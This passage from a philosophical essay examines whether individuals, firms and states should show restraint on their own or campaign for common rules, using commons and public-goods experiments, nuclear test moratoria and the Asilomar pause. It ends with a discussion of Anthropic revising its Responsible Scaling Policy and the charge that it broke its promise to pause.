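3. So there is no reason, and therefore no duty, to hold back alone.

The herders still have a duty to promote the common good, which here means working for a collective scheme and then keeping to it, even if some others cheat. The duty to organise is imperfect, since nobody can say exactly how much time and effort it requires, but a herder may not wait for someone else to begin. Johnson limits the whole argument to users too small to damage the commons by themselves.

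The first premise fits poorly with Johnson's table. If a herder who removes an animal gets back only 1/X because all X animals share the improvement, the whole improvement is worth about 1, and nearly all of it goes to other people. On a badly overgrazed pasture it would be worth more than 1. A herder who cared about her neighbours as much as herself would then have a good reason to remove the animal. Her sacrifice is pointless only if the fourth rule holds and someone else's animal eats what she saved. Johnson concedes that this rule does not always hold. His example is that when one person emits less carbon dioxide, nobody else gains an incentive to emit more. This overlooks that lower demand reduces fuel prices, which leads others to burn more, but they usually offset only part of the reduction. His argument is therefore stronger for grass and fish than for emissions, which are one of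 his main concerns.

### Murder, poison and pebbles

Johnson considers the objection that his reasoning would excuse murder, since no murderer can stop other people from murdering. He replies that every murder has its own victim, whom the murderer can spare regardless of what others do. One person's grazing, by contrast, does harm only in combination with other people's grazing.

A second objection concerns a poisoner who kills with many small doses, each harmless alone. Johnson answers that the poisoner controls all the doses and can be certain that stopping will prevent the death, whereas a herder controls only her own animals.

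In the next case, which Johnson finds harder, people throw pebbles onto a pile that will eventually crush an innocent person. No single pebble does any harm, and nobody controls the total. Johnson does not want to conclude that everyone may throw, so he looks for differences between the pebbles and the pasture. A herder who cuts back loses part of her living, while someone who keeps a pebble usually loses nothing. Johnson would judge the throwers less harshly if a dictator threatened to kill anyone who refused, though he thinks a heavy sacrifice weakens the duty without removing it. Most important to him, people already believe that nobody should contribute to killing the innocent, and he counts this shared belief as a collective agreement. No such agreement exists about how to use a commons when it first comes under threat.

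This answer is hard to reconcile with Johnson's reason for valuing agreements, that they give each person's restraint a chance of achieving something. Once everyone else is throwing pebbles, the general belief that killing is wrong gives restraint no such chance, yet Johnson still thinks it is wrong to throw. If the belief binds people even then, it should also bind someone who knows that their emissions contribute to deaths. Johnson replies that there is no public consensus that emitting is immoral. But it would be wrong for the villagers to throw pebbles even if they had never considered the ethics of doing so.

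Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, appeals to a similar intuition. Ten strangers hanging from the straps in a subway car discover that their combined weight is tightening a rope around someone's neck. Placani thinks each of them should let go, and that the same would be true with a million passengers. Placani uses the example against the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps, who holds that the main duty of people who together cause climate change is to promote collective action. Placani argues that their first duty is to stop contributing, as far as they can without an unreasonable burden.

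The verdict about the straps seems right, but letting go of a strap is easy. Johnson accepts that the case for unilateral restraint is stronger when it requires less sacrifice, because other people are more likely to hold back too, and each person loses less if the others don't. The subway car example therefore supports giving up a strap or a Sunday drive much better than it supports giving up a livelihood.

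### Restraint as part of the campaign

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, reached a conclusion like Johnson's by a different route. He looked for a defensible moral principle that requires individuals to cut their emissions and found none. His example was driving a fuel-hungry car for fun on a Sunday. As Freiman (2024) quotes him, our real obligations are "to get governments to do their job". He thought it better to enjoy the drive while working to make such drives illegal. In the 2005 paper, he still accepted that it is morally better not to waste fuel, and that people may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving. He denied only that individuals have an obligation to avoid it.

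The philosopher Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong in 2010. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, reconstructs and defends one of her arguments. Both Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that people should work for a political solution to climate change. Hourdequin's argument is that people with integrity act on their commitments in private as well as in public, so those who work for a solution will also avoid frivolous emissions. Hedberg says that someone who campaigns without cutting back is like a plantation owner who called for the abolition of slavery while keeping slaves. He makes an exception for emissions that serve the cause, such as those from Al Gore's tour of the United States to talk about climate change.

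The plantation owner is a misleading comparison, because he wrongs the people he enslaves whatever he thinks about abolition. A closer comparison is a woman who campaigns for higher taxes on people like herself but pays only what the law requires. Few people would call her a hypocrite, and the Sunday driver who wants a law against Sunday driving can claim to be in the same position. Hedberg sees that the argument is incomplete, pointing out that an atheist who works for a solution to climate change shows no lack of integrity by not praying for one, because she doesn't believe prayer would help. Integrity therefore requires restraint only if restraint helps the cause.

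Hourdequin argues that individual restraint can help collective action because it shows others that a person is serious. A politician who preaches restraint but lives lavishly invites doubt. In *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), Hourdequin adds that unilateral reductions can change the structure of a collective action problem and make it easier to solve.

The two mill owners from the earlier example show how this could happen. Suppose an owner's guilt about exploiting a neighbour who had held back cancels the 2 he would gain by pumping. Pumping is then worth 0 to him whatever the neighbour does, as neglecting the dyke was. If both owners feel this way, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and seeing one of them stop first could convince the other to stop too. The effect depends on people who notice restraint and want to return it, and only experiments can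 show how common they are.

Johnson had already accepted some of this in 2003. He thought private reductions could keep up campaigners' morale and show that they were sincere. They could also be a form of what he called "pioneering", since people who live without a car learn where public transport is most needed. But he feared that private reductions would replace political work because they are more comfortable. People who turn down their own heating decide how far to go, and nobody presses them to do more.

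US surveys that Hedberg cites suggest that neither individual restraint nor political action on climate change is common. In one survey, 76% of respondents said it was important to walk or cycle instead of driving, but only 15% of them often or always did so. In surveys from about the same time, only about 10% of Americans had contacted a politician about climate change in the past year, and about a quarter of those had not asked for action. Hedberg suggests appealing to people's private values to draw them into politics, by arguing that anyone who thinks they should cut their own emissions should, for the sake of integrity, also support a collective solution.

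In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), Johnson went further and accepted an obligation to make limited reductions. He still denied that anyone has to cut back to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. He saw the reductions as serving the primary obligation to organise and support collective schemes. Hourdequin agreed in reply that people have some obligation to reduce their emissions, and thought much of the remaining disagreement was about how effectively personal reductions spur wider change.

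Hedberg correctly says that Johnson retracted his denial of a duty to cut emissions. But Johnson kept his view that the duty to campaign for a common rule comes first, and that affects how much restraint he can require. If the purpose of cutting emissions is to support that campaign, how much a person cuts should depend on who is watching. An environment minister may have to give up flying for pleasure to be believed, while someone whose habits nobody sees would communicate little by changing them.

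### Organising as a precaution

Johnson bases the duty to organise on the common good, which gives a passing stranger as well as a herder a reason to help save the pasture. The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn accepts this duty but adds a stricter one. In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn starts from the rule that people who do something risky, such as putting on a firework display, must take reasonable precautions against harming others. Grazing is risky when many others are grazing too. A herder can be certain of not contributing to the pasture's ruin only if she removes all her animals, but she may have no other way to feed her family. She can instead work for a collective agreement, which Kahn counts as a reasonable precaution because it makes ruin less likely.

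On this account, the duty to organise is both a *negative* duty not to harm people and a *positive* duty to help them. Even someone who thinks morality forbids harm but does not require help would have to accept it. The duty requires more of the herders than of bystanders, and it concerns this particular pasture rather than good causes in general. How much a herder must do depends on their other responsibilities, how serious and likely the harm is, and whether the effort could succeed.

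Kahn gives two reasons why cutting back alone is usually a poorer precaution than organising. It saves the pasture only if nearly everyone does it, while a smaller group may be enough to set up an agreement and enforce it. Without a common decision, each herder also has to guess at her fair share of the cuts, since one may have more children to feed and another may have skills that would let her live on fewer animals. But Kahn counts restraint as a way of organising if the herder also explains it to the others and criticises those who don't follow, because she is then trying to establish a norm.

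The firework comparison is inexact because a safety barrier reduces the danger from the display it surrounds, whereas a herder's campaign does nothing about the effect of her own sheep unless it succeeds. If she campaigns with little hope and keeps her whole herd on the grass, it is odd to say that she has taken precautions. A more convincing reason why she owes more than a bystander is that she helps to create the danger and profits from doing so. This reason supports Kahn's ranking of contributors above bystanders even where campaigning is a poor safeguard.

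### Ninety polluters and one lake

In a later paper, *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) asks which moral principles people could reasonably reject, realistically assuming that most people, but not all, will follow a given principle. A ban on every act that sometimes combines with others to do harm would demand too much. For example, it would forbid any well-off person from moving to a working-class neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood may become too expensive for its residents if many do. Kahn compares two narrower principles using the example of a lake.

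Twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any amount of all three together produces a gas that kills six people. Keeping any one chemical out of the lake completely would prevent the deaths. Under Parfit's principle, which applies to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, only the twenty who release A have to stop. Under Nefsky's broader principle, which is based on whether an act could help, all ninety have a reason to stop while the outcome is still open.

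If everyone complied, Parfit's principle would prevent the deaths with the least sacrifice, but it fails if even one of the twenty goes ahead. The table shows the chance that nobody dies, assuming that each person required to stop under a principle does so with the same probability, independently of the others, and that everyone else carries on.

| Chance that each person complies | Parfit's principle (20 people) | Nefsky's principle (90 people) |
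|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 82% | 98% |
| **95%** | 36% | 56% |
| **90%** | 12% | 17% |

Kahn prefers Nefsky's principle because it is more reliable when some people don't comply. She also thinks it is fairer, since Parfit's principle puts the whole burden on the twenty only because they are few, and they have done nothing to deserve it. The table supports her on reliability, but it also shows that the protection disappears quickly. At 90% compliance, telling seventy more people to stop improves the chance of safety by only five percentage points.

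Kahn suggests making Nefsky's principle less demanding by allowing a few exceptions for people with strong reasons, as when a city bans petrol cars from its centre but exempts disabled drivers. That works for exhaust fumes, which do more harm the more cars there are. At the lake, one exemption for each chemical would be enough to kill six people, because each chemical on its own follows the weakest-link rule, so one person who releases it can make the restraint of everyone else who held back from releasing it useless.

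A regulator could do much better by banning chemical A, inspecting the twenty people who release it and making the other seventy share the cost. Governments can choose one rule where several would work, divide the burdens fairly and assure people that others will comply. Kahn's main conclusion is that individuals have a *collectivisation duty*, a duty to help create or reform a body or scheme able to prevent the harm. She takes the idea from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. What the duty requires depends on which bodies and schemes already exist. People may need to join a political party, press a government to act or found a new organisation, and they have to adjust their efforts to what others are doing. Once a scheme exists, they have to comply with it and make sure it keeps working.

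Kahn adds a duty of restraint for cases where serious harm is imminent and a scheme would probably come too late. Without it, she argues, people who would suffer in the meantime could reasonably reject the whole set of principles. Both duties are *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. The duty of restraint applies only while the harm is still avoidable, and it ends once an effective scheme is in place.

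The conditions for this second duty can be hard to meet together. If a government that can compel people cannot act in time, volunteers who have no assurance that others will join them may not act in time either. At the lake, they would probably fail unless nearly all of them complied. Restraint in the meantime makes more sense where the harm comes in degrees, because even a partial response spares somebody.

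### Whether campaigning is any less futile

One citizen's campaigning is also very unlikely to change the climate, as Soon pointed out. Johnson answers part of this objection. A greedy neighbour can graze the grass that a careful herder saves, but nobody can take the benefit of her organising in the same way. Organisers can also warn people, appeal to their interests and propose penalties, while a herder who quietly removes a sheep does none of these. Campaigning is therefore harder to exploit, but this doesn't show that one person's campaigning has much effect. Opponents can campaign too, and the firms that would lose most from a rule often have the money to do so.

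In *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, Maltais (2013) weakens the duty in response to the objection. He argues that an average person can expect to have only a tiny influence on governments and other people, whichever method they choose. He also thought it unlikely that governments would limit emissions in time. He concludes that nobody is obliged to invest heavily in campaigning or to make burdensome cuts in their own emissions. He thinks people should still make cuts that burden them little or not at all, and vote for the parties with the best climate policies, because the burden of voting is about as small as its effect. Such a vote could eventually lead to a large burden on the voter, but only once the policy burdens others too.

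Maltais finds an argument from fairness for limiting one's emissions before any scheme exists. If the world can safely emit only a fixed further amount, whatever someone emits today leaves less for people who will later have to live within the limit. Cutting back early could therefore be part of doing one's fair share. But the argument holds only if there is a reasonable chance that governments will impose a limit, and Maltais thought there was not. His view has the uncomfortable result that citizens owe less when their governments are more likely to fail to impose one.

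Hedberg warns that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling and says that people should act as if politics could work. This is good advice for a movement, since widespread despair would destroy it, but it is less helpful to a single citizen, because one person's private despair is no more likely to ruin a campaign than one person's Sunday drive is to cause a coastal flood.

It is better to choose between stopping alone and campaigning for a common rule by comparing how much damage each can be expected to prevent. Suppose a thousand mills share an outlet, each does the same amount of damage, and a rule would stop them all. An owner who stops alone prevents a thousandth of the damage that the rule would prevent. Campaigning therefore does more good than stopping if it raises the chance of getting the rule by more than one in a thousand. For a rule that would bind ten million drivers, the threshold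 is one in ten million.

The required chance falls as the group grows, but each member's influence over the rule usually falls too. If both fall in the same proportion, campaigning gains no advantage from the size of the group. Campaigning is more likely to be the better choice for people with unusual influence, such as the largest mill owner or an engineer who advises the water board. An owner can often do both, since he can rest his mill and sign a petition on the same day. He has to choose only when he doesn't have enough time or money for both.

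Kahn offers two other replies. One is Kagan's point that a small chance of crossing a threshold can be reason enough to act. The other is the philosopher Christopher Woodard's argument that people can have a reason to play their part in a good pattern of action even if the others are unlikely to play theirs. Kahn admits that some of these replies may also support cutting back alone, so someone who uses them to defend campaigning cannot dismiss restraint as futile. The case for putting the rule first must then rest on its practical advantages, such as the assurance it gives and the clear limit it sets on each person's burden.

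### What would discharge the duty

The easiest way to claim to have done one's part is to promise to obey a rule that does not yet exist. A mill owner who says "I would stop if everyone had to" gives up nothing while no rule is in prospect, so even an owner who dreads the rule can say it. Voting for the rule also takes little effort, but a vote counts directly towards adopting it, whereas a promise helps only if it leads other people to act differently.

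Others can rely more on an owner's promise if he cannot quietly drop it. Suppose the outlet will be safe if thirty mills stop, and the owners can sign a contract that takes effect once thirty have signed. Signers give up nothing until then, but each signature brings the rule closer and commits the signer to it. An owner who says he supports a common rule but refuses to sign, without a good objection to the terms, gives the others reason to doubt him.

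Johnson does not expect firms to adopt costly protection alone if less careful rivals would then drive them out of business. But he condemns people and firms that actively oppose agreements that would bind everyone. By this standard, a mill company fails in its duty if it praises regulation in public while paying a trade association to prevent it. An owner evades his duty more subtly if he insists on a national rule but rejects a workable one for his own outlet. Kahn's requirement to respond to what others do rules this out, because the owner is not helping to build a scheme.

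An actor's further obligations depend on how much it contributes to the danger and how much power it has to change the rules. Björnsson describes a standard he thinks is typical of activists. They would blame a person at least a little for doing nothing about a problem that person knew of, if he or she was well placed to help without much sacrifice and was not busy with something equally important. A household might meet this standard by voting and occasionally writing to a representative. A large company with its own lawyers and engineers would have to do considerably more, such as helping to draft a workable rule and giving the regulator the information needed to enforce it.

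Preparing for the rule is also evidence of sincerity. Johnson notes that firms sometimes make environmental improvements early because they expect a law to require them. Public support for the law encourages this, while undermining the law leaves firms that acted early with costs they will not recover in the market. A mill owner could improve his drains now so that he can afford to stop pumping at high water later.

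The duty to organise is a duty to make an effort, so an owner can fulfil it and still lose the vote. Losing does not automatically entitle him to keep pumping. If the water is close to the top of the dyke and stopping his mill could still help, Kahn's second duty gives him a reason to stop it that night.

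## How one actor's restraint affects what others do

A mill owner who stops alone may achieve more by influencing his neighbours than by stopping his own mill. In the earlier example of a thousand equal mills on one outlet, stopping alone prevents a thousandth of the damage that a common rule would prevent. If his example also raises the chance of the rule by one in a thousand, it roughly doubles the good he can expect to do. If his neighbours conclude that the problem is already being solved, and the chance falls by the same amount, his sacrifice achieves nothing on balance. Whether he should stop alone or seek a rule therefore depends partly on how others respond.

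### Moving first

Even if everyone is purely self-interested, how others respond to one actor's restraint depends on how their precautions combine. Varian's results discussed so far assume that actors choose at the same time. Suppose instead that one actor commits to a level of effort and the other sees it before choosing.

Acting first can raise the safety of a dyke that protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Suppose one owner wants 6 units of work on each stretch and the other wants 4. If they choose at the same time, any common level from 0 to 4 is stable, so two owners who expect nothing of each other will both do nothing. But if one builds to 4 first, the other will match him, because each unit the second owner adds raises the lowest stretch. The first owner can foresee this, so he has no reason to stop below 4, and he has no reason to go higher because one of the two wants no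 more than 4. Varian concludes that when actors move in turn, weakest-link safety always settles at the best of its stable levels.

Where safety depends on total effort, an actor who moves second adds only enough to reach the level he wants. Suppose one farmer wants 15 units of earth on a shared wall, and a neighbour with less to lose wants 6. If they choose at the same time, the farmer adds all 15. If the neighbour chooses first, he adds nothing and the farmer still adds 15. If the neighbour had added 4, the farmer would have added only 11, so the total would have been the same and nobody would have been safer.

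If the farmer goes first, he can refuse to do anything and leave the neighbour to do 6 units. He may prefer the worse wall to doing 15 units himself, so the total is either 15, as before, or 6. The refusal works only if he cannot change his mind later. It fails when they choose at the same time, because if he expected 6 units from the neighbour, he would want to add 9 of his own. Moving in turn can lower total-effort safety but never raise it, and Varian advises anyone who wants the most security to let the actor with the lower ratio of benefit to cost go first.

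At the outlet with two mills, a selfish neighbour pumps whatever the first owner does, so restraint there neither spreads nor gets offset.

*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with 192 students that tested the total-effort prediction. Pairs of players divided tokens between private accounts and a shared account, which was worth more to one player than to the other. In one version, the players' targets were 15 and 6 tokens, like those of the farmer and his neighbour.

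| Who moves first | Predicted total | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 15 | 14.3 |
| **Player with the lower target** | 15 | 13.3 |
| **Player with the higher target** | 6 | 10.2 |

The total fell when the player with the higher target went first, as Varian's model predicts, but by less than it predicts. Going first did not benefit these players, who earned 1,203 points on average, compared with 1,289 when both players moved at once. Giving little as the first player was also risky because second players sometimes punished it. When the player with the lower target went first, the second player gave less than was in their own interest in about half of the games, usually after the first player had given little or nothing. According to *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players who can choose when to move avoid the order that lowers the total.

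Generosity by the first mover had less effect. In another version, one player valued the shared account so much more that the model predicts that player will make all the contributions, whoever goes first. When this player went first, the result was close to that prediction, and the second player rarely added anything in return. Gächter and colleagues conclude that people will punish a first mover who free rides but are unwilling to reward one who contributes.

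### Conditional cooperation

Other experiments are more encouraging about the effect of good examples. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the giver, so contributing one left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but the group as a whole 0.6 better off. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others did.

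Each student filled in a table with the amount they would give for each average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three in their group. A die roll then picked one student in each group whose table would count, so the answers affected real money. Because they played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, however much the others gave. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give less than the others, and only four students matched the others exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions usually decline when groups play repeatedly. Some people give nothing and the rest give slightly less than they see others give, so the average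 falls from round to round.

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications, which together had more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, and free riding was frequent.

Some of this behaviour may come from confusion. When people play the same game with computers, so that nobody else benefits from what they give, about half still look like conditional cooperators. But in another experiment that varied the payoffs, about a quarter of participants matched other people's contributions only when doing so made the group better off. Their behaviour looks more like following a social norm than misunderstanding the game.

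Conditional cooperation could add to the effect of one actor's restraint. Suppose that people on average give 0.4 tokens more for each one-token rise in the others' average contribution. If one member of a group gives an extra token, the rest initially give 0.4 tokens more in total, whatever the size of the group. They then respond to one another's increases, which brings their total response to a little over half a token in a group of four and about two-thirds of a token in a very large one. One actor's restraint would then have roughly one and a half times its direct effect.

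This calculation assumes that people notice the change. In a group of ten thousand, one person who gives ten more tokens raises the average by a thousandth of a token. Unless that happens to tip somebody into giving more, the others will give what they would have given anyway. So the inefficacy argument applies to setting an example as well as to taking the precaution. It is weaker for a large company, a state or a celebrity, whose conduct other people can see.

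Experiments like these can separate the willingness to reciprocate from the fear of a bad reputation, but they can't show that a company's managers would respond as students do. A firm that follows a rival's restraint may lose customers to a third firm that doesn't, a risk the game leaves out. But firms and states also deal with one another for years and can respond to restraint or aggression later, which gives even selfish ones a reason to reciprocate that the one-shot game removes.

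Governments may also find restraint easier to defend at home when others show it. In survey experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, voters were more likely to support costly climate policies if other countries adopted them too. But these voters were responding to action by several governments, so the results provide little evidence about the first one to act.

### Whether restraint makes a campaigner believable

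Some experimental evidence supports Hourdequin's claim that personal restraint shows others that a campaigner is serious. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber asked 3,646 people in the United States to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When asked about his own energy use, he described either a modest home with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill.

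His home strongly affected his credibility, which averaged 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one, on a scale from −1 to 1. It had much less effect on support for his policy. For five of the six policies, support was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when he had the modest home. For renewable energy, which was already popular, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

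A second study, with 1,772 participants, found that a researcher could recover his credibility by changing his habits. A researcher who used to fly all over the world but now gave most of his talks by video was about as credible as one with a small carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether support in a survey leads to political action.

The results apply more clearly to a campaigner who urges personal restraint than to one who only wants a law. In every version of the talk, the researcher also advised his audience to fly less and save energy at home, so his large house contradicted his advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether listeners would think less of the Sunday driver who asks only for a ban on Sunday driving.

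It also can't show whether a modest home helps or a large one hurts, because every participant heard about one or the other. *Leading by example from high-status individuals* (Westlake, Demski and Pidgeon, 2024) can separate such effects because it included a comparison group. Of the 1,267 British adults surveyed, about four-fifths read a description of an interview with a politician or celebrity who called for new technology, international agreements and changes in behaviour. The leader had either kept up five changes, such as flying less and eating less meat, for two years or not yet made them. The remaining fifth read a similar report that mentioned no leader.

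People were less willing to change their own behaviour after reading about a leader who had not changed than after reading about one who had. The difference was small, with averages of 1.14 and 1.35 on a scale centred on zero. But people who read about the leader who had changed were no more willing than those who read the report without a leader, even though 53% of participants agreed that they would be more willing to change if politicians, business leaders and celebrities went first.

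The token experiment of Gächter and colleagues also suggests that a bad example discourages people more than a good one encourages them. A public figure who campaigns for a rule may therefore have to show restraint to avoid weakening the campaign, even if doing so persuades nobody new. This reason for restraint is weaker for people whose private habits are never discussed.

### Whether restraint weakens support for rules

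People who feel they have done their part may be less willing to accept a rule that demands more. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), by the political scientist Seth Werfel, tests this in Japan, where the government had asked the public to save electricity after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people and gave half of them a checklist on which to mark the energy-saving steps they had taken. According to Stanford News (2017), those who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

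Further surveys suggested that people felt they had done enough. Werfel sent the checklist to about 200 people who had first answered without it, and opposition to government action rose most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with only one very easy step had no effect. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel warned against applying the findings to people who spend their lives campaigning for government action.

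The experiment changed whether people thought about their savings, not how much they had saved. It shows that congratulating people on their restraint can reduce support for a rule, but not that restraint itself does. In other surveys, people who behave in environmentally friendly ways are more likely to support environmental policies. This is consistent with Werfel's result, because concern about the environment can lead someone to do both, while a reminder of past efforts slightly weakens their support.

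Cheap government measures can also draw support away from stronger ones. In one experiment with 201 people, 70% would introduce a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer. When they could also sign households up to a green energy plan by default, only 55% chose the tax, with or without the plan. In a larger experiment, a similar option to enrol workers in a pension plan did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so the drop was not just reluctance to adopt two policies at once. People seem to have hoped that the green energy plan would be enough.

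In a later experiment in the same series, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the energy plan first. When people in the second group also learned how little the plan would reduce emissions, support for the tax was 72%, and they liked the plan no less. This suggests that actors who hold back in public may avoid weakening support for a rule if they say plainly how little their restraint achieves without one. A firm does the opposite when it presents its voluntary standards as proof that regulation is unnecessary.

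Later studies disagree about how common crowding out is. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, including that individuals rather than industry bore the policy's costs.

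Those costs may explain much of the disagreement. Werfel asked about a tax, which people who had already turned down their heating might see as a second sacrifice for the same problem. A rule aimed at a few large polluters would require nothing more from those people. The risk of crowding out would then be greatest when a campaigner wants a rule that binds the people who have been holding back voluntarily, as a rule for all the mills would.

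### Pauses in science and weapons testing

The pause on recombinant DNA research, which led to the Asilomar conference, began with restraint in a single laboratory. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Its signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the main techniques and could lose their lead over other researchers by pausing.

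The pause held until the conference, where participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines and required the researchers it funded to follow them. Within five years, one laboratory's postponement had become a field-wide pause and then a collective system of precautions.

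Conditions were unusually favourable to restraint. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the scientists knew one another, and most depended on public money, so the funder could enforce rules. The pause was also short, and little commercial profit was yet at stake. Private companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines, so the case offers little evidence about how competing firms would respond. It also cannot show that Berg's restraint caused the rules, because the same safety worries could have produced both.

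States have also tried stopping first. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The American government refused, arguing that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and that it could not adequately verify a ban. The Soviet Union extended its pause several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. It resumed testing in February 1987.

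The pause still indirectly weakened one objection to a common rule, that outsiders could not monitor a ban. In 1986 a private American group arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which helped to show that such monitoring was possible.

In October 1991 the Soviet Union announced another moratorium, and this time others followed. France suspended its tests in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt that autumn, which President Clinton later extended. But China went on testing until 1996, and France briefly resumed in 1995. In September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although it has not come into force.

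The same government took much the same step twice within seven years, before and after the end of the Cold War, and got very different responses. In 1985 the American government was like the mill owner who prefers to pump whatever his neighbour does, so a Soviet pause could not change its decision. By 1992 enough members of Congress were willing to stop if others did, as in the assurance game, and a rival's pause gave them some of the assurance they needed.

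Two cases like these show that rivals sometimes reciprocate restraint and sometimes don't, but a state can't use them to estimate how likely its own rival is to follow. Well-known cases may also give too gloomy a picture, because people remember arms races better than weapons that nobody built. States have abandoned most of the thirty or more nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

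## AI developers who pause alone or call for common limits

AI developers now use these arguments in public to explain their own decisions. A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI systems, and Chinese rivals follow some months behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over such systems and their use for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers. His own company helps to create these risks. A large enough catastrophe would harm people everywhere, whichever company's system caused it. A developer that slows down lowers the risk from its own systems, but its rivals may carry on.

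### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises about future AI models. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

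This was a promise of unilateral restraint, except in extreme emergencies. But Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, explained that the company had also hoped rivals would adopt similar rules, in what it calls a "race to the top". If a model crossed a dangerous threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It expected from the start that it could not provide some of the later safeguards alone.

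Some of this worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now done so. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks when they wrote rules for AI developers. But nobody knew whether the rivals that had copied a way of planning for danger would also copy a costly pause.

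Other parts of the plan failed. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments moved slowly. Some later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which reported that no developer can yet protect its models against the most capable state hackers.

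Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now lists security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights only as a recommendation for the industry, and it has removed the language that implied a duty to pause. In place of that language, Anthropic promises to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

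According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification for changing its policy is a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the replacement argument, and as in George's case, the replacement would be more dangerous. A second justification is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

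Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, according to its published version history (Anthropic 2026). Version 3.1, from April, clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, request outside review of the risk reports. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026 and was still in force at the start of July, mainly revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None of these versions restores the commitment to pause, and Anthropic would have been free to pause without any policy.

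### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Before version 3.0, critics had already accused Anthropic of abandoning a promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under third-level safeguards without having defined the fourth in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

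If Anthropic promised to pause, it has let down the people who relied on that promise, even if a pause would have achieved nothing. The replacement argument doesn't answer their complaint, which is about a broken promise rather than danger. A better answer would be that Anthropic never promised to pause in these circumstances.

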